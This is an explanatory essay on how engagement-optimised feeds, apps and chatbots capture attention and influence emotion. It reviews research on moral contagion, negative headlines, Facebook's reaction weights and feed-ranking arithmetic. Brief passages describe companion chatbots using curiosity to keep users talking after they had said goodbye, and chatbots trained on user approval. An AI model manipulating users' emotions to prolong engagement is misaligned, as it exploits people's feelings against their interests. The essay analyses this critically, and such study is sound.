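# Emotional manipulation by engagement-optimised technology and its relation to attention capture

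## What are attention capture, engagement optimisation and emotional influence?

Companies that run social media feeds, mobile apps, games and chatbots usually earn more when people use these products more, so they measure use closely and adjust the products to increase it. This is called engagement optimisation. For years critics said that these companies were competing for people's attention. Many now say that the products have begun to influence people's emotions. This criticism draws on economics, software design and psychology, and the people who make it often mean quite different things.

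Attention capture means drawing and holding a person's attention, whether or not they would choose on reflection to give it. Emotional influence is a looser term that covers any effect a product has on how someone feels or, through those feelings, on what they do.

### Attention as a scarce resource

The economic idea that attention is scarce goes back to Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. In a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce because the rabbits eat it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a blog post on the essay, also quotes a less famous point, that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Simon used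 to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but they didn't cancel their subscriptions.

Simon, writing about managers, advised that an information system should absorb more information than it puts out, so that the manager spends less time receiving it. A business that earns money from the hours people spend receiving information has an incentive to increase those hours.

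The writer Michael Goldhaber made early use of the phrase "attention economy" in a conference talk, *The Attention Economy and the Net* (1997). He argued that the internet could not really be an economy of information, because information was already in vast oversupply, while the attention that flowed back the other way was scarce and desirable. He had people in mind more than companies, with stars gathering attention and fans giving out more than they got. The business sense became prominent a little later. Thomas Davenport and John Beck's 2001 book *The Attention Economy* defined attention as "focused mental engagement on a particular item of information" and advised firms on how to win it, including by appealing to emotion. In *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto*, Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues (2024) complain that the book treats feelings as mere means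 of grabbing attention, and they quote its remark that Davenport and Beck were not ruling out an appeal to sex, violence and food. The manifesto is a polemic, but the quotation suggests that the interest in emotion is not new.

James Williams, a former Google strategist, argues in *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) that the danger of abundant information is that people lose control over where their attention goes, not that they use it up. He compares the problem to the video game Tetris, where the supply of blocks is endless but the player loses only when they fall too fast to steer. This is why the definition of attention capture mentions what a person would choose on reflection. The amount of attention alone doesn't distinguish someone absorbed in a novel for six hours from someone who meant to check one message and looked up six hours later.

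### Why companies measure use, and how they raise it

A service funded by advertising sells the chance to show people advertisements. Each extra minute of use makes room for more of them, and each click helps the company choose which ones to show. A subscription service gets no such payment per minute, but people who stop opening an app tend to cancel it, so managers watch use as a sign of who will renew. Subscription companies therefore have less reason to maximise time spent, though they still want customers who come back and would miss the product. Those that sell chatbots also have some reason to limit use, since they pay for the computing power behind every reply while the monthly fee stays the same.

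Engagement is use as measured by clicks, replies, viewing time, messages sent and return visits. Williams traces how these figures came to govern design. Advertisers had long been unable to tell which of their spending worked. The web changed that, because a site could record what each visitor looked at, and cookies (small files stored in the visitor's browser) let companies follow the same person from page to page and then from site to site. Firms built analytics software to handle the data. The software displayed advertisers' measures, such as clicks, impressions and time on site, and site owners began to judge everything by them, including the parts of a site that carried no advertising.

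Three techniques turn such figures into changes in a product.

- **A ranked feed** is a list of posts or videos that software puts in a separate order for each user. For every candidate item the software predicts how likely this user is to click, reply or watch to the end. It combines the predictions into a score and places the highest scores at the top.
- **An A/B test** compares two versions of a product. The company shows each version to a randomly chosen group of users and looks at what the groups do. Since only chance decided who saw which, the company can put a difference in behaviour down to the version, and it usually keeps the one with the better numbers.
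- **A chatbot trained on user feedback** is a program that writes replies, and that its makers have adjusted in the light of how users reacted to earlier ones. The reactions may be thumbs-up marks or choices between two answers. Training makes replies of the kind users favoured more likely.

None of the three requires a theory of why people responded as they did. An engineer can learn that a red badge brings people back without learning whether it made them curious or anxious. An hour of viewing is recorded the same way whether the viewer spent it laughing with a cousin or unable to stop reading about a war. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Clicks and viewing time are evidence of revealed preferences. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference, although a person can like a reply in the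 moment and think worse of it the next day.

### Persuasive technology and Williams's objection

The Stanford psychologist B. J. Fogg founded a field of research on computers that persuade. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion as "an attempt to shape, reinforce, or change behaviors, feelings, or thoughts". An attempt requires intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg reasoned that machines have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only through the intentions of the people who make it, give it to others, or adopt it to change themselves, as a dieter does with a calorie counter.

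Fogg also sorted computers by the role they play for the user. As a tool, a computer makes an action easier, and as a medium, it provides an experience, such as a simulation. It can also act as a social partner, a role chatbots clearly fill, by praising people, taking turns or greeting them by name. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, holds that such social cues trigger automatic responses, such as empathy and anger.

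The 1998 definition includes feelings, but the same paper recommends that researchers concentrate on behaviour, partly because they can measure it without relying on self-reports. *Persuasive Technology*, the later book, leaves feelings out and narrows the definition in its introduction to "any interactive computing system designed to change people's attitudes or behaviors". So the academic field settled on much the same kind of measure as the advertisers, also because actions are easy to count.

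Fogg's practical advice still involved emotion, however. In Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, from the Web 2.0 era, he said that in almost all cases "emotions are the gateway to changing attitudes and behaviors". He advised designers to ask what state the user is in and what state would help. On his account, persuasion in real life begins by unsettling someone, who then looks for a behaviour that will reduce the anxiety. His example of a hard new behaviour was giving up smoking, and most of the early persuasive systems were about health. But he also recommended that people be "unaware that they're being persuaded", which is hard to reconcile with the 1998 paper, where avoiding deception is one of the few values that every design should respect. The method is not limited to good causes, and a designer can use the same sequence of unease and relief to bring someone back to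 an app.

Williams objects that this technology serves its makers' goals rather than its users'. People want to learn the piano or see more of their families, but product teams track views, time on site and clicks. Nobody, Williams writes, gets up in the morning hoping to spend as long as possible on social media. He compares the technology to a satellite navigation device that keeps taking people to the wrong place. They would return that device to the shop, yet they put up with something similar from the devices that direct their attention. The companies behind those devices compete by appealing to impulse over intention. As an example, he cites Nir Eyal's *Hooked*, a manual that teaches designers to form habits through a cycle of trigger, action, unpredictable reward and "investment" by the user.

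The argument is strongest as a point about measurement. A company that optimises for time on site has no way to notice when that time stops serving the user's purposes. This does not show that the two usually conflict. A learner may want to spend the time on a language course, and people sometimes want to waste an evening. Williams relies on his experience inside the industry and on analogies, and does not measure how often users regret their time. He also grants that persuasive design can serve people well. The chapters that make this argument are mostly about distraction, habit and biases in decision-making, and they mention outrage as another reward that can keep people looking. Later in the book, Williams treats moral outrage as a harm in its own right that the competition for attention makes worse.

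### Emotion, mood, arousal, valence and attachment

Psychologists disagree about how to distinguish kinds of feeling, but the everyday cases are clear enough. An emotion is a fairly short response to something in particular, such as anger at a driver who cuts in. A mood lasts longer, often for hours, and need not be about anything. Williams quotes Nikola Tesla's example of a person who looks for the reason for a sudden sadness when a cloud has merely covered the sun. The term "emotional state" covers both emotions and moods. Each also affects the other, since an irritable mood makes the next driver more annoying, and a run of small annoyances can leave someone irritable all afternoon.

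Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. The two vary separately. Delight and contentment are both pleasant, but delight involves higher arousal. Fury and gloom are both unpleasant, but fury involves higher arousal, and a furious person is far more likely to write a reply. Studies that count cheerful and gloomy words measure valence, which is not enough to distinguish fury from gloom.

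Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular person, animal or thing. A small child shows it by running to one parent when frightened and protesting when that parent leaves. Adults show it when they miss someone, or when no substitute will do. Attachment survives changes of feeling, so a woman can be furious with her sister and remain just as attached to her. Most people would readily swap one weather app for another, but someone who has confided in the same chatbot every night for a year may not accept a replacement so easily. Some writers therefore speak of an "attachment economy".

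Goldhaber came close to this in 1997, when he observed that television gives viewers "illusory attention", the passing sense that the person on the screen is looking at them. He thought few people would watch without an illusion like this. He also thought few people would say a computer understood them. But a chatbot responds to what the user has just said, which makes its illusion of attention much harder to see through than television's.

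### Three claims about technology and emotion

"Technology now targets emotions" can mean that emotional content holds attention, that products change how people feel, or that products use people's emotional states against their interests. Each of these could be true even if the others were false, and each requires different evidence.

Researchers test whether emotional content holds attention by comparing how long people look at emotional and neutral material, or how often they click on each. Williams cites a study of 100 million articles shared on Facebook, in which phrases such as "make you cry" and "shocked to see" were among the most common in the most successful headlines. The finding is consistent with emotion holding attention, but it doesn't show that the emotion caused the headlines' success. It also doesn't show how readers felt afterwards, since a person can follow a murder trial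 closely without any lasting change in mood.

Finding out whether a product changes how someone feels requires comparing how they feel with how they, or a similar person, would have felt without it. The change may be for the better, as when a message from a friend cheers someone up on a bad day. It also doesn't have to come from emotional content. Someone who stays up until 2 a.m. solving chess puzzles will probably be short-tempered at breakfast. If the company was only trying to increase the number of puzzles solved, the bad temper is an emotional by-product, meaning a change in feeling that nobody intended.

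To show that a product uses people's emotions against their interests, one must show that the emotions helped steer their behaviour and that they ended up worse off as a result. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting emotional vulnerabilities* explains that people dislike guilt, shame and fear and often make decisions to escape them, so these feelings can be used to push people towards a choice. For example, a website might label the button for declining insurance "No, I'd rather leave my children unprotected". Print and television advertisers used this technique long before apps existed. Emotional targeting is when a company deliberately infers or provokes a feeling to influence what a person does. Whether it is also manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

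In 1998, Fogg listed a computerised slot machine among the ethically doubtful cases. Its animation and storytelling make gambling more compelling, and an observer with a stopwatch could confirm that players stay longer at the livelier machine. Finding out whether they leave elated or miserable would take a questionnaire and a control group. By Fogg's assessment, which he admitted was highly subjective, the manufacturer and the casino gained while players lost money and time. But players lose money at dull machines too. To show that the casino had used players' excitement against them, one would have to know how much they would have chosen to spend when calmer, and whether the excitement caused the difference.

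## Can capturing attention be separated from arousing emotion?

Capturing attention can sometimes be separated from arousing emotion. A jigsaw app may hold someone's attention for an hour without stirring much feeling, and a song may move someone who is barely listening. But emotion is one of the things that directs attention, so a company that wanted only attention would still end up arousing emotion. It is therefore too simple to say that technology has moved on from attention to emotion.

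### How emotional material draws attention

Psychologists have usually distinguished two ways in which attention moves. It can be drawn involuntarily, as by a sudden flash, or directed on purpose, as when someone looks for a friend's red coat in a crowd. *Attentional Bias for Positive Emotional Stimuli* (Pool, Brosch and colleagues, 2016) discusses emotional content as a possible third influence. It works quickly and without intention, like the flash, but also depends on the observer's state.

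A common test of whether pleasant things draw attention shows two pictures or words side by side, one pleasant and one neutral. Both vanish, and a target appears where one of them was. Someone who responds faster when the target replaces the pleasant item was probably already attending to that side. Pool and colleagues combined 243 studies that used this test or similar ones, with 9,120 healthy participants. On average, participants favoured the pleasant material by 0.26 standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that lets researchers compare effects measured in different ways. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 SD small.

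That figure is probably too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were missing from the analysis, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.15. The effect also varied a lot with the test, from 0.13 in the side-by-side version to 0.51 in tests where words or pictures flash past one at a time. All of these results concern attention over fractions of a second. The bias was larger for where attention went first (0.30) than for how hard people found it to look away (0.19), so the laboratory evidence is weaker for holding attention, which is what app companies need to do.

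The effect depended most on whether the material was relevant to something the participants cared about at the time. How pleasant it was made no detectable difference. Pictures of food produced an effect of 0.35 when the experimenters had taken account of hunger or cravings, and only 0.11 when they had not. Pool and colleagues also compared pleasantness, arousal and personal relevance directly in the 85 studies that allowed it. Only relevance still predicted the effect, though by a narrow statistical margin. If they are right, how strongly an emotional picture attracts attention depends a good deal on who is looking and when.

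Pool and colleagues left out unpleasant material, which is what most critics of social media worry about. In the experiment reported in *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking*, people watched television news while tweets appeared on a tablet beside them. They looked at the tablet longer when the tweets were negative, and remembered those tweets better. This setup is much closer to how people use their phones, but the differences were again small, at a few percentage points.

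### Moral and emotional words in shared posts

Brady, Gantman and Van Bavel (2020), in *Attentional capture helps explain why moral and emotional content go viral*, tested whether words that capture attention in the laboratory also spread on social media. They showed people a rapid stream of invented tweets with different kinds of word as hashtags. People who have just spotted one target in such a stream usually miss a second that follows closely. According to the same psychologists' Scientific American article, *Why Moral Emotions Go Viral Online*, participants noticed moral words such as "mercy", emotional words such as "weep" and words that are both, such as "abuse", more often than neutral words such as "coast". In nearly 50,000 real tweets about politics, the words that had captured attention in the laboratory were also associated with more retweets. Differences in arousal could not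 fully explain why these words captured attention.

The inference from capturing attention to being retweeted is the weak step. Pool and colleagues found the largest effects in tests that used rapid streams, so such tests may overstate how strongly words like "evil" capture attention. "Evil" also differs from "maze" in much more than how strongly it captures attention. People write "evil" when they are making a political point, and their followers may share the post because they agree with it.

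Those tweets came from an earlier and more famous study, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). Brady, Wills and colleagues counted words that are both moral and emotional in hundreds of thousands of tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each such word went with about 20% more retweets, and the effect compounds in their model, so two words would go with about 44% more. They called this "moral contagion", but it differs from the emotional contagion that Facebook once tested on its users, because the 2017 study measured how far messages spread and not what anyone felt.

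Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reran the analysis on the original data and got the same result. They then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, and in one of those two the effect disappeared once they controlled for factors such as follower count. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. The letter count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and it was a better predictor of sharing than the count of moral-emotional words taken alone in five.

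Some of the failures are weaker evidence than others. The collection about the Women's March held fewer than 4,000 tweets, too few to rule out an effect of the original size, and the one about the 2016 US election included only tweets that had already passed 1,000 retweets. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss, because that collection held 151,035 tweets and each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% less sharing.

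In reply, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 messages, following a plan registered in advance. It found 15% more sharing per word. The paper also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found a 12% increase (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The pattern is real, though smaller than the first report suggested. But this answers only half of the objection. Burton and colleagues also argued that a correlation in a huge collection of tweets may not be causal, and adding more tweets doesn't resolve that. People who write "shame" and "evil" may be writing about subjects, and for audiences, that produce sharing anyway.

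Crude measurement could be part of the problem, since word lists can't easily distinguish "be kind" from "what kind". *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), which is unfinished work, used a small language model to assess the moral content of tweets in all nine disputed collections. Moral content predicted retweets in seven, including #MeToo. But the analysis held emotional wording constant, so the result provides little evidence about emotion. The size of the estimates is also suspicious. For gun control, the estimate went from no detectable effect to 3.7 times as many retweets, although the model matched human judgements of moral content only slightly more often than the word lists did (72% against 68% to 70%).

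Researchers disagree about which feelings help a post spread. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that each negative word in posts by members of the US Congress was associated with 12% to 45% more sharing. In *Emotions and virality*, Pivecka, Ratzinger and Florack (2022) had coders identify the emotion that five Austrian party leaders seemed to be trying to provoke in over 3,000 tweets. Tweets coded for high-arousal emotions were shared more, but those coded for unpleasant emotions were shared less. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that the effect of moral-emotional wording on Chinese social media depends on the topic and on who is posting, and can reverse.

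### Negative headlines and clicks

Randomised experiments avoid much of this difficulty. Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, used to A/B test several headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

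Those percentages are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. That difference can matter to a website that shows headlines hundreds of millions of times, but the effect on each reader is small. Making a headline longer had a larger effect than making it more negative. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines, not single words, so a version containing "awful" may have differed from the alternatives in other ways.

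Robertson and colleagues found that words of sadness raised clicks and words of joy lowered them, as they had predicted. Words of fear also lowered clicks, which they had not predicted, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Moral words lowered clicks too, which seems at odds with the Twitter studies. Robertson and colleagues suggest this is because people use sharing to show publicly which side they are on, whereas nobody sees what they click. If so, retweet counts are a poor guide to what holds attention.

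Clicks are also a poor guide to feelings. Robertson and colleagues say that a preference for negative headlines does not mean that readers felt worse. Emotion can also fade while exposure continues. Lewis (2025), in *Normalizing*, reprints the abstract of a study by Daniel Effron and William Brady, which states that repeatedly hearing about the same wrongdoing dampens people's emotional response to it. Someone who sees a scandal in their feed every day for a week may therefore react less strongly each day.

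### Four relations between attention and emotion

So attention and emotion are not rivals, but they aren't the same thing either. A product can combine them in at least four ways.

Most of the experiments above concern emotion as a means of getting attention. An editor picks a gloomy headline because it gets clicks, and would switch to a cheerful one if it got more.

Advertisers often capture attention in order to arouse emotion. A perfume company, for example, buys a thirty-second advert so that viewers will associate a feeling with its perfume. If they watch but feel nothing, the company has wasted its money. Attention may also change mood outside advertising. *A look at the free-viewing paradigm in eye-tracking research* suggests, as a possibility rather than a finding, that keeping one's eyes on happy faces could improve one's mood.

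A person's emotional state can also make the same content hold their attention more strongly. The closest evidence in Pool and colleagues' work comes from the food pictures, which held more attention when they matched what participants craved, but hunger isn't an emotion. When a study had tested the same people in both a neutral and an altered mood, Pool and colleagues used only the neutral results, so their average doesn't show whether it is easier to hold the attention of sad or lonely people.

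In the remaining arrangement, an emotional bond gives someone a reason to return. People phone their mothers without being prompted by a notification, and someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may open the app in the same way. Studies of glances and clicks are of little use here because a bond takes weeks or months to form.

Each of these links between emotion and attention would need a different experiment to detect it. To test whether emotion is only a means to attention, a company could replace an infuriating post with an equally gripping chess puzzle and see whether it lost anything. To test whether the feeling is the goal, it could hold viewing time steady and vary what viewers feel. To test the role of vulnerable states, it could show the same people the same content in different moods and compare their responses. To test for a bond, it could switch off every prompt and count how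 many people still came back.

### Hard cases

For a platform, an outrage post is usually a clear example of emotion serving attention, because the platform's revenue depends on people viewing the post rather than on their anger. For the person who wrote it, attention may instead serve emotion. A tenants' group that posts about a cruel landlord wants readers' attention only so that it can make them angry, because angry readers sign petitions. The same post can therefore fit two of the four descriptions, depending on whose purpose is considered. Readers who share it have their own purposes, and some of them may not be very angry.

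A calming music app shows that technology can influence emotion without capturing attention, so emotional influence is not just a more advanced or more sinister form of attention capture. The app's makers set out to change how people feel, at the listener's request, and they succeed best when the listener stops paying attention and ideally falls asleep. *Auditory and cross-modal attentional bias toward positive natural sounds* notes that people may deliberately turn their attention to pleasant things to steady themselves under stress, and an app can help with that. But if the makers start sending messages that make users anxious about a broken streak of daily sessions, they are provoking a bad feeling to win back attention, in a product that people bought to feel calm.

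Someone who scrolls through bad news late at night when already low may be in a loop, in which low mood makes the news harder to put down and the news lowers their mood further. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* gives some support for the second effect, citing studies in which negative news left people sad, angry, stressed or anxious. The large studies can't test the first effect, which would show that an emotional state makes a person's attention easier to hold. Upworthy's records give only totals for each headline, so they can't show whether unhappy people clicked more. A person could also read bad news for an hour because it is important and feel low because it is bad, so the experience many people will recognise isn't enough to establish a loop.

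### Is curiosity an emotion?

A cliffhanger notification, such as "Someone you know just posted about you", captures attention by withholding information. Whether that counts as using emotion depends on whether curiosity is an emotion, and psychologists' main theories of emotion imply different answers.

Theories that list a few basic emotions, such as fear and happiness, tend to leave out curiosity, as does the eight-emotion dictionary that Robertson and colleagues used. Theories that describe feelings by valence and arousal can place curiosity on only one of the two scales. It is activating, but it can be pleasant when the answer is a page away and maddening when someone withholds it. In the account that Pool and colleagues favour, emotion starts with a person's sense that something bears on their current concerns. Curiosity about what an acquaintance has been saying about you would easily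 count as an emotion on this account, but an idle wish to know the capital of Mongolia probably wouldn't.

The headline experiments don't help much with this question. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" contains a negative word, but it also makes people want to know the answer. Most of the headlines that Robertson and colleagues print as examples also withhold something, so the tests mainly compared headlines that all aroused curiosity. The closest they came to testing curiosity itself was an exploratory result in which words of anticipation lowered clicks. But people can anticipate something without being curious about it, as when a child who knows what is coming counts the days to a birthday. The dictionary's scores for anticipation also agreed less well with human judgement than its scores for sadness or joy.

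Whether curiosity counts as an emotion affects how other findings are interpreted. In experiments on companion chatbots, curiosity helped keep people talking after they had said goodbye. Anyone who counts curiosity as an emotion can call that emotional influence, but by that standard every detective novel and quiz show is emotional influence too. It seems better to report curiosity separately, and to call a cliffhanger emotional when it works by producing a tension that people want to be rid of. A trailer for next week's episode mostly doesn't do that, but the notification about an acquaintance's post may well, because the reader has to open the app to find out whether there is anything to worry about.

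### Which relations go beyond attention capture?

Using emotion is an ordinary way of capturing attention, not something beyond it. Newspaper editors said "if it bleeds, it leads" long before anyone ranked a feed. Software may use emotion more efficiently and on a larger scale. It may also leave people miserable, and that harm would be worth measuring, but it would be a by-product of the company's pursuit of attention.

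The other three do go further, for different reasons. When attention is only a means to changing a feeling, viewing time no longer measures success, so it can't show whether the perfume advertisement worked. Using attention to change feelings is therefore a separate kind of influence, but not necessarily a worse one, since the calming app does it too.

Using people's emotional state to keep them engaged goes further than capturing their attention, because the state can weaken the judgement they would need to leave. Someone who is frightened or lonely at 2 a.m. may be unable to consider whether to stay. The distinction is not sharp, since bored and tired people have always been easier to hold, and a television channel that is popular with insomniacs isn't necessarily preying on them. A stronger case for manipulation needs evidence that the product responds to the emotional state, for instance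 by showing more distressing posts to people who linger when they are low. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

An emotional bond goes further than captured attention because it doesn't depend on what is on the screen. Someone whose attention a video has captured is free once the video ends. A person attached to a particular chatbot may come back even when it has nothing new to offer, and may grieve if the company withdraws it. Leaving is then painful, and self-control over notifications won't remove that pain. Losing a human friend is painful too, and few people would want to live without friends, so a bond alone doesn't prove harm. The difference is that one company owns the chatbot and can change its behaviour, raise its price or shut it down.

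## How can a system that maximises engagement come to exploit emotions?

A company can exploit its users' emotions without anyone there intending to. This can happen if its software favours whatever people respond to and their feelings affect how they respond. But the same process can also fill a feed with jokes, or leave its emotional tone unchanged, depending on which responses the software favours and how feelings affect them.

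### How a feed scores a post

To score a post, a ranked feed usually multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and w₁ is the weight, or number of points, the company gives a like. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that the probabilities come from software trained on past behaviour, mainly on how similar users responded to similar posts. Engineers set the weights by hand.

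Twitter was the first major platform to publish its ranking formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The formula scored a post by predicting how users would react to it and giving each reaction a weight. The 2026 code of X, as Twitter is now called, still works this way. Documentation on Mintlify lists negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting, so a post that seems likely to provoke those actions loses points. In the working weights X released in August 2026, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. YouTube ranks videos mainly by how long it expects someone to watch. It ranked them by clicks until 2012, when it changed because clickbait thumbnails had spread across the site.

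Emotion affects the results of these formulas, though none has a term for anger or joy, because it changes the probabilities. The weights determine how much each change counts.

Facebook's weights are the best-documented case. In January 2018 the company reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents. Facebook also multiplied the points according to how close the two people interacting were. The example below leaves out this multiplier, and its probabilities are invented.

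| Predicted action | Points | Holiday photo | Post about a council scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 4% |
| Comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **1.15** |

The user is more likely to respond to the photo, but the scandal ranks first, mostly because of the comments. Suppose every emoji reaction to the scandal is an angry face, and the company stops counting angry faces. The scandal's score falls to 0.95, but it still ranks first.

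### Facebook's extra weight for angry reactions

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, each counted as much as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. People were posting less and talking to each other less on the site, and Facebook wanted to reverse this. It reasoned that people who chose an emoji had been more strongly affected by a post, because choosing one took more effort than tapping "like". Facebook was therefore using emotional intensity as a signal, regardless of which of the five emotions people chose.

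Early on, one employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Some employees proposed giving these reactions less weight, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide. Others pointed out that posts that provoke anger may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

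In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four times that of a like, and in 2020 to one and a half times. That September it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice that of a like. Its data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. According to one internal document, people used Facebook as much as before. If that is right, the company had gained little engagement from three years of promoting angry posts.

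A writer at Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that news reports had made too much of anger, since "love" carried the same extra weight and people clicked it about 25 times as often (11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry"). This is a fair objection to the claim that Facebook singled out anger. But a post likely to attract "angry" reactions still gained five points for each one expected, and those posts were disproportionately the ones Facebook's own staff considered harmful.

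The "angry" button was also ambiguous. Mark Zuckerberg once suggested that people use it to show that they disliked something, although this made Facebook show more posts of that kind.

The reaction weights were probably not the main way anger entered the feed. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but still weighted comments far above everything else. Divisive posts reliably attract comments, so Narayanan suspects this change backfired too, though he says nobody outside the company can know.

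### How a weak link with anger changes the feed

A post's score need not depend much on anger for a feed to become noticeably angrier. Suppose that the posts a user could see vary in score and in how much anger they express, and that both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Measure both in standard deviations (SD) from the average of this pool, and call the correlation between them *r*. A post's expected anger is then *r* times its score, so

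average anger of the posts shown = *r* × average score of the posts shown.

If the feed shows the top 10% of posts, the cut-off is 1.28 SD above the average. The average score above that point is the height of the bell curve there, divided by the share of posts shown: 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755. With a correlation of 0.2, the posts shown are angrier than the pool by

0.2 × 1.755 ≈ 0.35 SD.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any platform. With a weak correlation of 0.2, anger accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores, yet the angriest tenth of the pool would fill about 17% of the feed.

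The effect grows as the feed becomes more selective. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds. At the same correlation, choosing the top 30% would raise average anger by 0.23 standard deviations, and choosing the top 1% would raise it by 0.53. A platform that starts recommending posts from strangers has far more posts to choose from, so the posts it shows can become angrier on average even if nobody changes the weights.

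The effect vanishes if anger is unrelated to the score, or if the user scrolls through the whole pool. If the correlation is negative, the feed is calmer than the pool. That could happen if angry posts mostly get people blocked and the platform gives blocks a large negative weight. The same arithmetic applies to amusement or tenderness, so a feed can become both angrier and funnier than its pool. The arithmetic works less well when the relationship between an emotion and the score isn't a straight line, for example if mild irritation brings replies but fury makes people close the app.

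The derivation concerns the anger in posts, not in their readers. Its direction is consistent with *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter that found more anger in the ranked feed than in a chronological one.

A system can come to exploit emotions without engineers labelling any posts as angry. Narayanan illustrates this with matrix factorisation, a method made famous by a competition to improve Netflix's film recommendations. The method starts from a large table of who liked what and searches for hidden qualities that would explain the pattern. With enough data it can rediscover film genres, although it represents them only as numbers. "Makes this person furious" could be one of those hidden qualities too.

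The same thing could in principle happen with moods, though this is speculation. Some feeds take account of what a person has just been looking at, so software could detect that someone is in a state in which they keep watching sad videos, and supply more of them, without representing sadness at all. That would exploit a vulnerable state, which goes beyond ordinary attention capture. But predictions about individuals are poor. On most platforms people engage with under 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. Narayanan thinks these systems are powerful mainly in the aggregate, because they are good at finding what a large number of people will respond to.

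He also rejects the idea that platforms have programmed psychologists' insights into their ranking software. The software mostly finds patterns in behaviour, which can lead to absurd results. Some websites carry advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus, probably because one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity and the system counts that as success. It does not record the disgust that everyone else feels.

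### What people do and what they want

A company that ranks content by users' behaviour relies on revealed preferences, assuming that people want what they click on. Economists often make this assumption with good reason, since people may claim to want more documentaries than they will ever watch. But viewing figures don't measure whether people were glad to have watched.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a platform tries to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. Each user has impulsive preferences and reflective ones, which psychologists often call System 1 and System 2. If the next item appeals to the user's impulsive preferences, the user watches it regardless of their reflective preferences. Otherwise, the user decides whether to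 continue based on their reflective preferences.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows what follows. A session begins with *n* worthwhile items, each of which gives the user 3 units of benefit. Watching any item also costs 1 unit, because the user could have been doing something else. After the worthwhile items the reflective side wants to stop. But each further item has a probability *p* of tempting the user to watch it, and brings no benefit. The expected number of these extra items is *p* / (1 − *p*), so

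items watched = *n* + *p* / (1 − *p*)

welfare = 2*n* − *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Version of the feed | *n* | *p* | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 35 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| Far more tempting | 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

Making the feed more worthwhile and making it more tempting both raise viewing from 11 items to 19, so the two changes would look equally successful in an A/B test. But the first nearly doubles the user's welfare, while the second cuts it by almost half. In the full model, too, welfare can rise or fall as engagement rises, depending on what the platform changes about its content.

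The model doesn't include emotion. A tempting item could be an infuriating post or another chess puzzle. Applying the model to emotion requires the added assumption that strong feelings make people act on impulse more often, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

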